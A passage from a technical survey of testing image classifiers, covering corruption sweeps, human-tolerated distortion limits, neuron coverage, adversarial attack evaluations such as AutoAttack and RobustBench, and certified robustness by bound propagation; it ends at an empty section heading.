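A test set of clean pictures can slightly favour the wrong design. Mandal and colleagues' network scored 99.20% on clean test pictures when trained without random alterations to the training pictures, and 99.04% when trained with them. The difference was only three pictures, so it may be chance. The team kept the alterations because pictures taken in real fields will vary more.

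They also report accuracies of 98.71% and 99.05% on two other collections of plant pictures. But they retrained the network on each collection first, so these scores don't show how well the original network would handle pictures from somewhere else.

### Dividing the conditions into classes

A tester can make sure that snow gets enough tests by dividing the conditions of use into classes and testing each class. In conventional software, one or two tests can represent a whole class because all its members follow the same path through the code.

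A classifier has no such path shared by all sharp daytime pictures of cats. Suppose a tester puts a cat photograph in that class, and an attacker then changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. The altered picture still belongs in the class, but the classifier now labels it "dog". This one example proves that the classifier does not process all members of the class alike. If the network had only ordinary training, an attack can find such an example near almost any photograph, so nearly every class that people would define this way has the same problem.

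Cheng and Yan allow for classes that turn out to be wrong. In their definition, a class remains valid as long as all the test cases in it so far have produced the same result, such as "correct". When a new case produces a different result, engineers correct the system if it is at fault. If the system is behaving as intended, the testers refine the classes by splitting an option in two or adding a category.

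Refinement requires few extra tests. With fifty categories of two options each, testers need at most 4,900 tests to cover every pair of options. One refinement adds at most 200 more, by Cheng and Yan's formula.

One evaluation tested automatic splitting on a network that steers a car to keep it in its lane. The network takes six numbers as input, such as the car's sideways speed, and the evaluation sorted its output into five categories, from strong left to strong right. The range of each input began as a single interval. Whenever two test cases fell in the same intervals but produced different steering, the program split one of those intervals. After 1,000 test cases, sideways speed had 28 intervals. The next 79,000 cases raised this to only 41, so most new cases fitted the existing intervals.

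This result may not carry over to images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers instead of six. A split on one of them would produce a class such as "the red value of pixel 500 is above 0.43", which doesn't correspond to any condition of use.

Adding a category fails in a different way. Cheng and Yan prove that it always restores consistency, because the new category can separate the new case from all the earlier ones. For an adversarial example, the category would be "contains this perturbation", which gives no information about the next perturbation an attacker finds.

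Cheng and Yan try to avoid classes that contain a single case by also requiring that all inputs within a small distance of the new case give the same result. A program can check this exactly for some networks, but is too slow for large ones. Their faster method moves the new case in small steps towards a few of its nearest neighbours among the earlier test cases and notes where the result changes. This checks only a few directions, and an adversarial perturbation is unlikely to lie along any of them.

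Boundary-value testing has a related weakness. A tester checks the limits of each equivalence class, such as the strongest compression the classifier should tolerate, and assumes that milder compression is safe. This assumption is usually reasonable for corruptions, with exceptions such as glass blur. It is not reasonable for adversarial examples, because these limits are not the classifier's decision boundary.

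### Sweeps over noise, blur and compression

Domain testing works much better when the condition is a number that the tester can control. JPEG quality has about 100 settings, so with one encoder and 10,000 test images, a tester can cover every setting by classifying a million compressed files. Blur width and noise level vary continuously, but accuracy usually changes gradually enough that a tester can try a few levels and add more wherever accuracy drops. For the plant classifier, the obvious place to add levels is between the second and third noise levels.

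If a sweep shows that a classifier's accuracy falls below a required 95% at a certain noise level, engineers can specify a better camera, reject pictures noisier than that or train the network on noise. Because the measured accuracy is an average, it doesn't guarantee a correct answer on any particular image.

The tester can reuse the original labels, because a blurred picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. This is a form of what software engineers call *metamorphic testing*, checking that a known change to the input has the expected effect on the output. In *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022), a network correctly labelled a picture of a white shark but labelled its mirror image "washbasin".

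They also rotated handwritten digits from MNIST. A network with 99.26% accuracy on unaltered digits scored 96.23% with the rotation set to 30 degrees and 57.04% at 90. A network trained on rotated digits scored 98.45% at the 90-degree setting, so most of the digits were still distinguishable. This suggests the test was fair, even though sideways digits can be hard for people to read.

### Combinations of corruptions

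Real pictures often have several corruptions at once, such as noise, low light and compression. Testing three corruptions at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, takes 6³ = 216 combinations, and adding a fourth corruption raises this to 1,296. Each combination may require thousands of classifications.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, reduce the work by testing only some combinations and predicting the rest. If corruptions acted independently, this would be simple multiplication. A classifier that gets 90% of images right under one corruption, 80% under another and 70% under a third would get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, right under all three. Corruptions often interact, so TestifAI learns from pairs:

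1. Test the unaltered images, each corruption alone and every pair, at all levels. With three corruptions, this takes 1 + 15 + 75 = 91 tests.
2. Train a random forest, a standard statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict from the corruption levels whether the classifier will be right.
3. Use the forest to estimate accuracy for the 125 combinations of all three corruptions.

Arif and colleagues compared the estimates with full tests on four image tasks and one text task. On CIFAR-10, where they combined shot noise, brightness changes and JPEG compression, every estimate was within 5 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Across all tasks, more than 90% of estimates were within 10 points. That figure includes estimates for the 91 combinations used to train the forest. Even if all of those were within 10 points, at least 83% of the estimates for untested combinations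 were too.

The 27 combinations with all three corruptions at level 3 or above are the furthest from the forest's training data. The estimate of their average accuracy was off by at most 10.9 points on any task. The method needed 58% to 83% fewer classifications than full testing, partly because it stops a test early once the results settle.

A severe combination of alterations may also ruin the image. Arif and colleagues therefore measure how far the altered images differ statistically from unaltered ones, and a tester can exclude combinations above a chosen limit. The sum of the severity levels does not reliably predict whether an image is ruined. In one driving scene, four alterations with levels adding up to 10 left a plausible picture, while three alterations with the same total probably did not. The statistical measure is also imperfect, because some images with equal scores were recognisable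 and others were not.

TestifAI estimates average accuracy over a list of alterations that the tester chooses. Arif and colleagues say it does not apply to gradient-based attacks, which have no meaningful set of levels to combine.

### How much change should a classifier tolerate?

A sweep over distortion levels needs an upper limit, because it would be unfair to fail a classifier on pictures that people can't recognise either. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit by experiment. They argue that if a change doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the classifier's.

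They needed a way to compare very different changes, such as frost and blur. Their measure of *visual change*, written Δᵥ, combines two existing measures of image quality. One, VSNR, estimates whether people can see the change at all. The other, VIF, estimates how much of the original's visual information remains, with 1 meaning that nothing has been lost. For an original image x and an altered image x′,

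Δᵥ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and

Δᵥ = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

An altered image with a VIF of 0.3 therefore has a visual change of 0.7. This measure depends on the image as well as the corruption's setting. For example, the same increase in brightness can make objects clearer in a dark image but wash them out in a bright one.

Hu and colleagues chose the corruptions using a checklist of hazards for computer vision. They started with 50 image transformations from two software libraries and kept 45 that could cause a hazard. Thirty-one of these could vary continuously, and from those they picked eight that represented different hazards: colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

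About 2,000 people took part online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant decided whether it contained a car. Each transformation was tested on 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures. Five people judged each picture, for 80,000 answers in all. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture.

Hu and colleagues sorted the altered pictures by visual change and used a statistical test to find where people's performance began to drop. The *human-tolerated range* runs from zero to that point. They calculated it once for accuracy and once for consistency, meaning how often people gave the same answer for the altered picture as for the original:

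| Change to ImageNet pictures | Limit for accuracy (Δᵥ) | Limit for consistency (Δᵥ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |

These limits are high, probably because deciding whether an image contains a car is easy. Telling dog breeds apart would probably have lower limits. The limits also depend on the images. For JPEG compression of the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, both were 0.60.

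Each limit becomes a requirement for the classifier. For frost, the classifier must be at least as accurate on pictures with a visual change of up to 0.84 as on the originals. For changes of up to 0.91, it must also keep its original answers as often as it does when the frost is barely noticeable. Testers can check the second requirement without labels. The testing program draws pictures at random, alters them by random amounts within the range and measures the gap between required and actual performance.

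None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, some did much worse on altered pictures than on the originals. A network with ordinary training classified 99.5% of the original pictures correctly, but only 93.6% of the JPEG-compressed ones. The accuracy of RLAT, an adversarially trained network, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast was changed.

The ImageNet gaps are harder to interpret. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by only 0.45 percentage points under noise, and the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so the true gap could be zero. A classifier passes this check only if the test shows that it has no gap, so failing does not prove that it has one.

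The gap could also be small even if a program missed many cars, because only about one in a hundred ImageNet classes is a type of car. If Hu and colleagues drew test pictures evenly from all the classes, a program that always answered "not a car" would be about 99% accurate.

Their comparison with the standard corruption benchmarks is more useful. ImageNet-C doesn't include the strongest noise, blur or frost that people tolerated, and CIFAR-10-C doesn't include the strongest JPEG compression. Of seven networks, RLAT had the best score on CIFAR-10-C's JPEG images, at 99.1%. Over the full range that people tolerated, its accuracy was 94.4%, and its gap was only the fifth smallest. Testing at five fixed severities can therefore miss a weakness that appears when the tests cover everything people can tolerate.

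### Why invisible perturbations escape these tests

An adversarial perturbation that people can't see has a visual change of zero, so it is within the human-tolerated range. The principle that a classifier should recognise what people recognise therefore covers it, but the test doesn't, because the program only generates pictures with its eight transformations. Each transformation has a few adjustable settings, whereas an attacker can choose all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 perturbation separately. Blur, frost and JPEG compression are unlikely to reproduce the attacker's perturbation at any setting. Gaussian noise could in principle produce any perturbation, but it almost never produces a small adversarial one.

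Even if the program happened to generate an adversarial example, the classifier could still pass, because both requirements apply to averages over many pictures. To count adversarial examples properly, the tester would have to measure robust accuracy instead.

### Neuron coverage

Another group of tests is based on what happens inside the network. Testers of conventional software often measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run, because a fault in a line that never runs stays hidden. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, since almost any picture runs the same code.

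*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage* as a replacement. A neuron here is one of the network's small computing units, and a test set covers it if at least one image raises its output above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = neurons with an output above t for at least one image / all neurons.

With the threshold t at 0.75, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The figure depends heavily on t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the same input covers four of six neurons when t is 0 and only one when t is 0.75.

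*DeepXplore* alters images to activate neurons that earlier inputs did not, and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement means at least one network is wrong, so the tester can find errors without labels. Someone still has to work out which network is wrong.

*Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software* (Tian, 2021) describes DeepTest, which tests self-driving car models by adding effects such as rain and fog to road pictures and checking whether the steering changes when it shouldn't. It combines these effects to raise coverage. DeepTest found thousands of errors in three leading models from a public competition. Weather effects often cause errors anyway, so this total alone doesn't show that raising coverage helped.

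Neuron coverage may not catch these failures, because it counts neurons one at a time, while a network's answer depends on all of them together. If each of 100 neurons is either on or off, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, but two images could be enough to turn every neuron on at least once. Full coverage can therefore leave nearly all of the network's possible behaviour untested.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between neuron coverage and errors. They added a term to two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, that rewarded activating more neurons. They ran these attacks with different settings on eight networks, producing 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images in total. Of 64 comparisons between coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded, only two showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative correlation.

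These results apply to errors found by attacks, so coverage might still help find errors in ordinary photographs. The PGD attacks were also allowed to make large changes, with a limit of 25 or more levels out of 255 for each pixel value.

Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. The correlation between coverage and realism was negative in 44 of 64 comparisons and strongly positive in only one. This is a problem for any tool that generates its own test images, because "not a cat" may be a reasonable answer if the altered image no longer looks like a cat, or like anything a camera could produce. Someone then has to check the reported errors by hand or filter the images with an automatic measure of realism.

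Researchers have since proposed many other measures of coverage. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), some are meant to help testers find internal states that ordinary images rarely produce, on the theory that these states are more likely to cause errors on unfamiliar images. DeepGauge, for example, divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that such measures have only a limited correlation with robustness.

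NLC, from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), is one of the most prominent newer coverage measures. It uses no threshold and measures how widely neuron outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower NLC. If two images give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

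NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In the same example, starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, and starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

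Kim and colleagues describe better results for *input domain coverage*, which does not use the classifier's neurons. A second network summarises images by a few learned features, and the method measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. Its scores correlate strongly with the number of faults found. The method is closer to dividing the conditions of use into classes, except that a network chooses the classes.

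When coverage tools do find adversarial examples, the attack methods they use are probably the reason. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples are spread throughout the divisions that coverage measures create, while natural images are sparse there. A tool that searches for errors will therefore find adversarial examples whether or not it raises coverage. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared generating tests to raise coverage with following the gradient directly. The coverage approach uncovered fewer defects, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022).

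## How reliable are tests that search for the worst case?

If an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier on that image. A failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, because the search may have missed an error within the allowed range of image changes. Accuracy measured under an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful method is enough to break a defence, while its designers have to show that no attack can succeed.

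### Defences that hid the gradient

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed, without proof, that these defences withstood attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven appeared strong because of *obfuscated gradients*, which left PGD with no useful gradient to follow towards errors that were still there. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

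Some defences broke the gradient by making the output change in jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards but computed the gradient from a smooth approximation. Their attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 50% to 0% at ε = 0.031, about 8/255.

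Other defences added randomness, including one that resized and padded each image at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was of little use for attacking the next. Its designers called an attack over many draws "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, using their earlier method, expectation over transformation, and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

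A third group of defenses cleaned each image with a long calculation before classifying it. Gradients through such a calculation tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. PixelDefend, which uses a generative network for the cleaning, fell from 46% to 9% accuracy. The attack on Defense-GAN, which works in a similar way, only partly succeeded, causing errors on 45% of MNIST images.

The remaining two defences left the gradient usable, and both involved training the classifier on adversarial examples. The stronger one, standard adversarial training with PGD, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

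### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of a bad gradient:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM finds more errors than an iterative attack.
- Attacks without access to the network's weights find more errors than attacks with it.
- Accuracy stays above zero however large the budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can get more than one class right.
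- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A much larger budget does not produce many more errors.

An evaluator can check all five signs with little effort, but a defence that shows none of them may still be weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network. They object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases of obfuscation.

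Athalye and colleagues therefore also recommend an *adaptive attack*, designed after the defence is complete with full knowledge of how it works. Designing one takes skill and time, and the result depends on how hard the evaluator tries.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a fixed test that needs no tuning to address two weaknesses of ordinary PGD. PGD uses a constant step size, and a poorly chosen one can leave the search stuck well below the highest loss. The gradient of its usual loss, cross-entropy, can also vanish when the network is very confident.

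Suppose a network gives three classes the raw scores 3, 2 and 1. The probability of the first class is about 67%, and the loss has a normal gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 never changes the network's answer, but the probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein's alternative, the *difference of logits ratio*, is

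DLR = (Z_other − Z_y) / (Z₁ − Z₃),

where Z_y is the score of the correct class, Z_other the highest score of any other class, and Z₁ and Z₃ the highest and third-highest scores. It equals −0.5 for the scores 3, 2 and 1, and also for 300, 200 and 100.

Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the program halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
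- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a version of the DLR loss. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **Targeted FAB** is a minimum-norm attack aimed at each of those nine classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradient. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to an error.

Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 steps. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

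Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks from recent papers on defences. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and the network's designers had used an attack that needed far more computation.

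Results for three of the CIFAR-10 networks show why the test needs several kinds of attack. One has standard adversarial training, and the other two are defences by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. Each figure is the accuracy that remains after the attack, at a budget of about 8/255:

| Attack | Adversarial training | Pang and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper's own test | 47.0% | 31.4% | 52.4% |
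| APGD-CE | 44.8% | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 44.3% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Targeted FAB | 44.8% | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 44.0% | 0.0% | 18.5% |

A tester who ran only APGD-CE on the second network would have reported 89.5% accuracy instead of 0%. On the third network, FAB found no errors beyond those the network already made on clean images, while the search without gradients found the most.

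Croce and Hein also tested nine settings of randomised defences with an adapted version of AutoAttack that averaged 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of them. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

### How adversarial training works and what it costs

Croce and Hein found that the most robust networks all used some form of adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

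min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε. The inner maximum is what an attack looks for, so training alternates between two tasks:

1. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image in a small batch.
2. Hold the perturbed images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.

In adversarial training, PGD only approximates the worst-case perturbation, and a weak search can teach a network to resist only that search. The designers of thermometer encoding also combined it with adversarial training, using their own attack, and reported 80% accuracy. A stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

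The first drawback is computing time. Every PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with three steps takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. The Swin-L network that Reznik and colleagues tested had been trained this way for 300 passes through ImageNet. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that adversarial training may require a much larger network, which further increases the computation relative to ordinary training.

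The second drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most dependable because all 30 networks were compared with ordinary ones of the same design, while more than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a similar design.

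### The RobustBench leaderboard and the best current scores

The networks in Bunzel's survey come from RobustBench, which ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rules exclude defences that would make such a ranking unreliable. As *MultiRobustBench* (2023) summarises them, an eligible network:

- always gives the same output for the same image;
- has gradients that are not zero;
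- does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, acknowledges that the rules may bias the ranking, because a good defence could break a rule. The leaderboard's organisers accepted that risk to avoid listing defences whose robustness was greatly overestimated.

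AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of an eligible network, and it raises a flag when it detects signs of this. RobustBench invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially against flagged entries. It reports each entry's "best known robust accuracy", which is the lowest accuracy that any accepted test has found.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust network in Bunzel's July 2026 survey is a very large WideResNet that uses MeanSparse. It has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images. An attacker can still fool it on nearly a fifth of the test images it otherwise gets right, using changes few people would notice.

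For ImageNet, the usual budget is half as large, at 4/255. Reznik and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 62.3% and a clean accuracy of 79.7% for Swin-L, the highest of their four classifiers on both measures. These figures come from a random sample of 1,000 images, so the robust accuracy on the full validation set could be about three points higher or lower. A chart label in Bunzel's survey puts the top of the ImageNet range at 64%. The label is doubtful because the chart gives the same figure for CIFAR-10, while the survey's text gives 75.28%.

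### How much do stronger searches still find?

For networks with usable gradients, better attacks now lower accuracy by a few points instead of tens of points. On the 1,000 ImageNet images, Swin-L scored 63.9% under PGD with 100 steps and 62.3% under AutoAttack. A less robust ResNet-101 scored 46.5% under PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, identify one reason why PGD misses errors. PGD raises the loss by lowering the probability of the correct class, but an error occurs only when another class overtakes it. In one of their examples, PGD reduced the correct class to 30%, but the runner-up had only 20%, so the classifier was still right. Another perturbation of the same image left the correct class at 35% but raised a wrong class to 57%, causing an error even though the loss was lower (1.06 compared with 1.20).

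The SDM attack first lowers the probability of the correct class. To make a single wrong class the most likely, it then lowers the probabilities of the other wrong classes one by one. On adversarially trained networks, with three sets of images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, SDM's average success rate was 4.5 to 5.5 points higher than PGD's and about 4 to 4.6 points higher than APGD's.

Leaderboard scores are probably not inflated by that much. Liu and colleagues found that SDM and the full AutoAttack perform about equally well, but together they find more errors than either alone. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's older attack, which also compares the correct class with its closest competitor, had already closed much of the gap between PGD and SDM. The choice of loss therefore seems to explain a good part of SDM's advantage over PGD.

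Other researchers have tried to measure how good an attack is. AttackBench (2025) compares an attack with the best result that any attack in a pool achieves on each image. Suppose attack A finds errors in three images at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and attack B finds them at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The best distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. If S is the sum of an attack's distances, S_best the sum of the best ones and M the largest of the best ones, then for these three images the score is

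(3M − S) / (3M − S_best) = (1.8 − 1.1) / (1.8 − 0.9),

or about 78% for both A and B. Used together, they score 100%. The full index makes the same comparison using the area under a curve of robust accuracy against budget. The pool's combined results score 100% by definition, though, even if every attack in it misses a nearby error.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used this index to choose combinations of minimum-norm attacks. They selected the attacks using 17 robust networks and tested the combinations on 13 others, with up to 12,000 passes through the network for each image. At the usual budgets, the results depended on the norm:

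- In the ℓ2 norm, the new combination lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack. The largest difference was for an ImageNet network, which fell from 20.3% to 15.5%.
- In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the average difference was 0.6 points.
- In the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger, by 0.2 points.

The close agreement in the ℓ∞ norm suggests that current scores are near the limit of what today's gradient-based attacks can find. It is weaker evidence about true robust accuracy, because both sets of attacks include versions of APGD and may miss the same errors. Scionis and colleagues also warn that the new combinations, which contain no gradient-free attack, do not faithfully test defences that obfuscate their gradients.

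Some measures of a single attack's progress may be poor guides to whether its result is reliable. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing. Two networks adversarially trained with different budgets had similar loss curves and similar gradient stability from step to step, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. They differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first error.

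The study covers only one small network design, but its findings fit what Croce and Hein saw on CIFAR-10, where PGD's loss often levelled off below the value APGD reached. When the loss curve is flat, the search has stopped making progress, but a better search may still find an error.

### Large multimodal models

Researchers know much less about the worst-case errors of large multimodal models on plain classification. Scionis and colleagues and Reznik and colleagues attacked only ordinary image classifiers, so their 2026 results include no comparable robust accuracy for a multimodal model. Companies also keep the weights of many leading models private, so outside testers can use only gradient-free attacks or adversarial examples made for another network.

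Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP classifies confidently spread across nearly all directions of image space. This is indirect evidence that nearby errors are likely, but it doesn't show how many an attack would find at a perturbation size of 4/255.

An older test measured CLIP's errors directly, but under visible changes. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) altered ImageNet pictures in 22 ways, such as overlaying coloured patterns, to imitate people who try to get banned pictures past a website's filters. They kept the alterations weak enough for people to recognise at least 48 of 50 sample pictures. The main score counted a picture as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all three alterations reserved for testing.

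With 16 broad classes, the largest CLIP model fell from 88.0% on clean pictures to 55.5% on this score. The best ordinary classifier, a vision transformer, fell from 99.1% to 61.9%, and an older Inception-ResNet fell from 97.0% to 8.4%. The alterations did not depend on the model's answers, so a search aimed at CLIP would probably find more errors.

### The limits of the chosen budget, norm and images

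Robust accuracy can fall quickly when an attack slightly exceeds the training budget. Liu and colleagues used the SDM attack on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 58.8% of images at that budget, 80.2% at 12/255 and 92.6% at 16/255. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

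A different norm can change the result even more. The network with the best overall ranking in the ℓ∞ norm in their study kept 66.7% accuracy at 8/255, but its accuracy was 7.8% in the ℓ1 norm with a total change of 12. That total is about one level out of 255 per value if it is spread over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but an attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels. Visible alterations fall outside all these limits, and Stimberg and colleagues found that adversarial training with a norm limit did not help against them.

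A search also covers only the images the tester supplies. If they are all clean daytime photographs, the robust accuracy gives no information about pictures taken in snow or through a dirty lens. Even for the same kind of photograph, the score is an average. Swin-L's 62.3% means that AutoAttack found no error near 623 of 1,000 pictures, so a tester who wants to know about a new picture has to run the search on it.

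## Can it be proved that no adversarial example lies nearby?

This can be proved, but only for one image at a time and within a stated limit on the perturbation's size. Such a proof, called a *certificate*, covers every perturbation within the limit, including those no attack has tried. One method calculates how far such a perturbation can move the network's scores. Another, randomised smoothing, replaces the network's answer with a vote over noisy copies of the image and proves that no perturbation within the limit can change the winning class.

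*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact certification methods from conservative ones. Given enough time, an exact method always either proves that no adversarial example lies nearby or finds one. A conservative method may fail to certify an image even when none does.

### Passing an interval through a small network

Suppose a network has two pixels as input, two ReLU units and one score, which means "cat" if it is positive:

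h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f = 0.25 − h₁ − h₂.

For the image (0.5, 0.5), both units output 0 and the score is 0.25, so the answer is "cat". With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, each pixel can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. A certificate has to show that f stays positive for every such image.

*Interval bound propagation* tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. The difference x₁ − x₂ runs from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 has the same range. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 0.2. The method's lower bound on the score is then 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15, which is negative, so it can't certify the image.

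The image is in fact safe. For h₁ to reach 0.2, the second pixel must be 0.4, but for h₂ to reach 0.2, it must be 0.6. Interval arithmetic bounds the two units separately, even though both read the same pixel, so it allows a combination that no image can produce. This error also compounds with depth. If a unit has 100 inputs, each uncertain by 0.1 either way, and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, its value is uncertain by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Several such layers can make the bounds useless.

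### Tighter bounds from straight lines and separate cases

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of the pixels by bounding each ReLU between straight lines. If the input a to a ReLU lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the output is never above the line from (−0.2, 0) to (0.2, 0.2), so

ReLU(a) ≤ 0.5a + 0.1.

Adding this bound for the two units gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.2 = x₁ − 0.3.

The second pixel cancels out, which interval arithmetic could not show. Since x₁ is at most 0.6, the sum is at most 0.3 and the score is at least −0.05. This bound is better than −0.15, but it is still negative, so it does not prove that no adversarial example lies nearby.

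What remains is the gap between the line and the ReLU, which is widest at a = 0, where the line gives 0.1 and the ReLU gives 0. *Branching* removes the gap by treating the two halves of a ReLU as separate cases:

- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.05.
- If x₁ − x₂ is positive or zero and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is negative, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.2, so the score is again at least 0.05.
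- If neither is negative, h₁ + h₂ is exactly 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2, and the score is at least 0.05.

These cases cover every image within the budget, so the answer is always "cat".

*Mixed-integer programming* gives the same problem to a general-purpose solver. For a ReLU with input a between l and u, it adds a variable z that must be 0 or 1, along with four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ uz, h ≤ a − l(1 − z).

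Setting z to 1 forces h = a, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. The solver then looks for the lowest score over all pixels and all choices of z. The method is exact because z must be a whole number. If z could be a fraction, the conditions would allow everything up to the straight line above.

It also makes the method slow. With 50 ReLUs whose inputs could be on either side of zero, there are 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Practical tools first calculate linear bounds, which often show which side an input is on or rule out many cases at once, and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

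### Results from the 2026 verification competition

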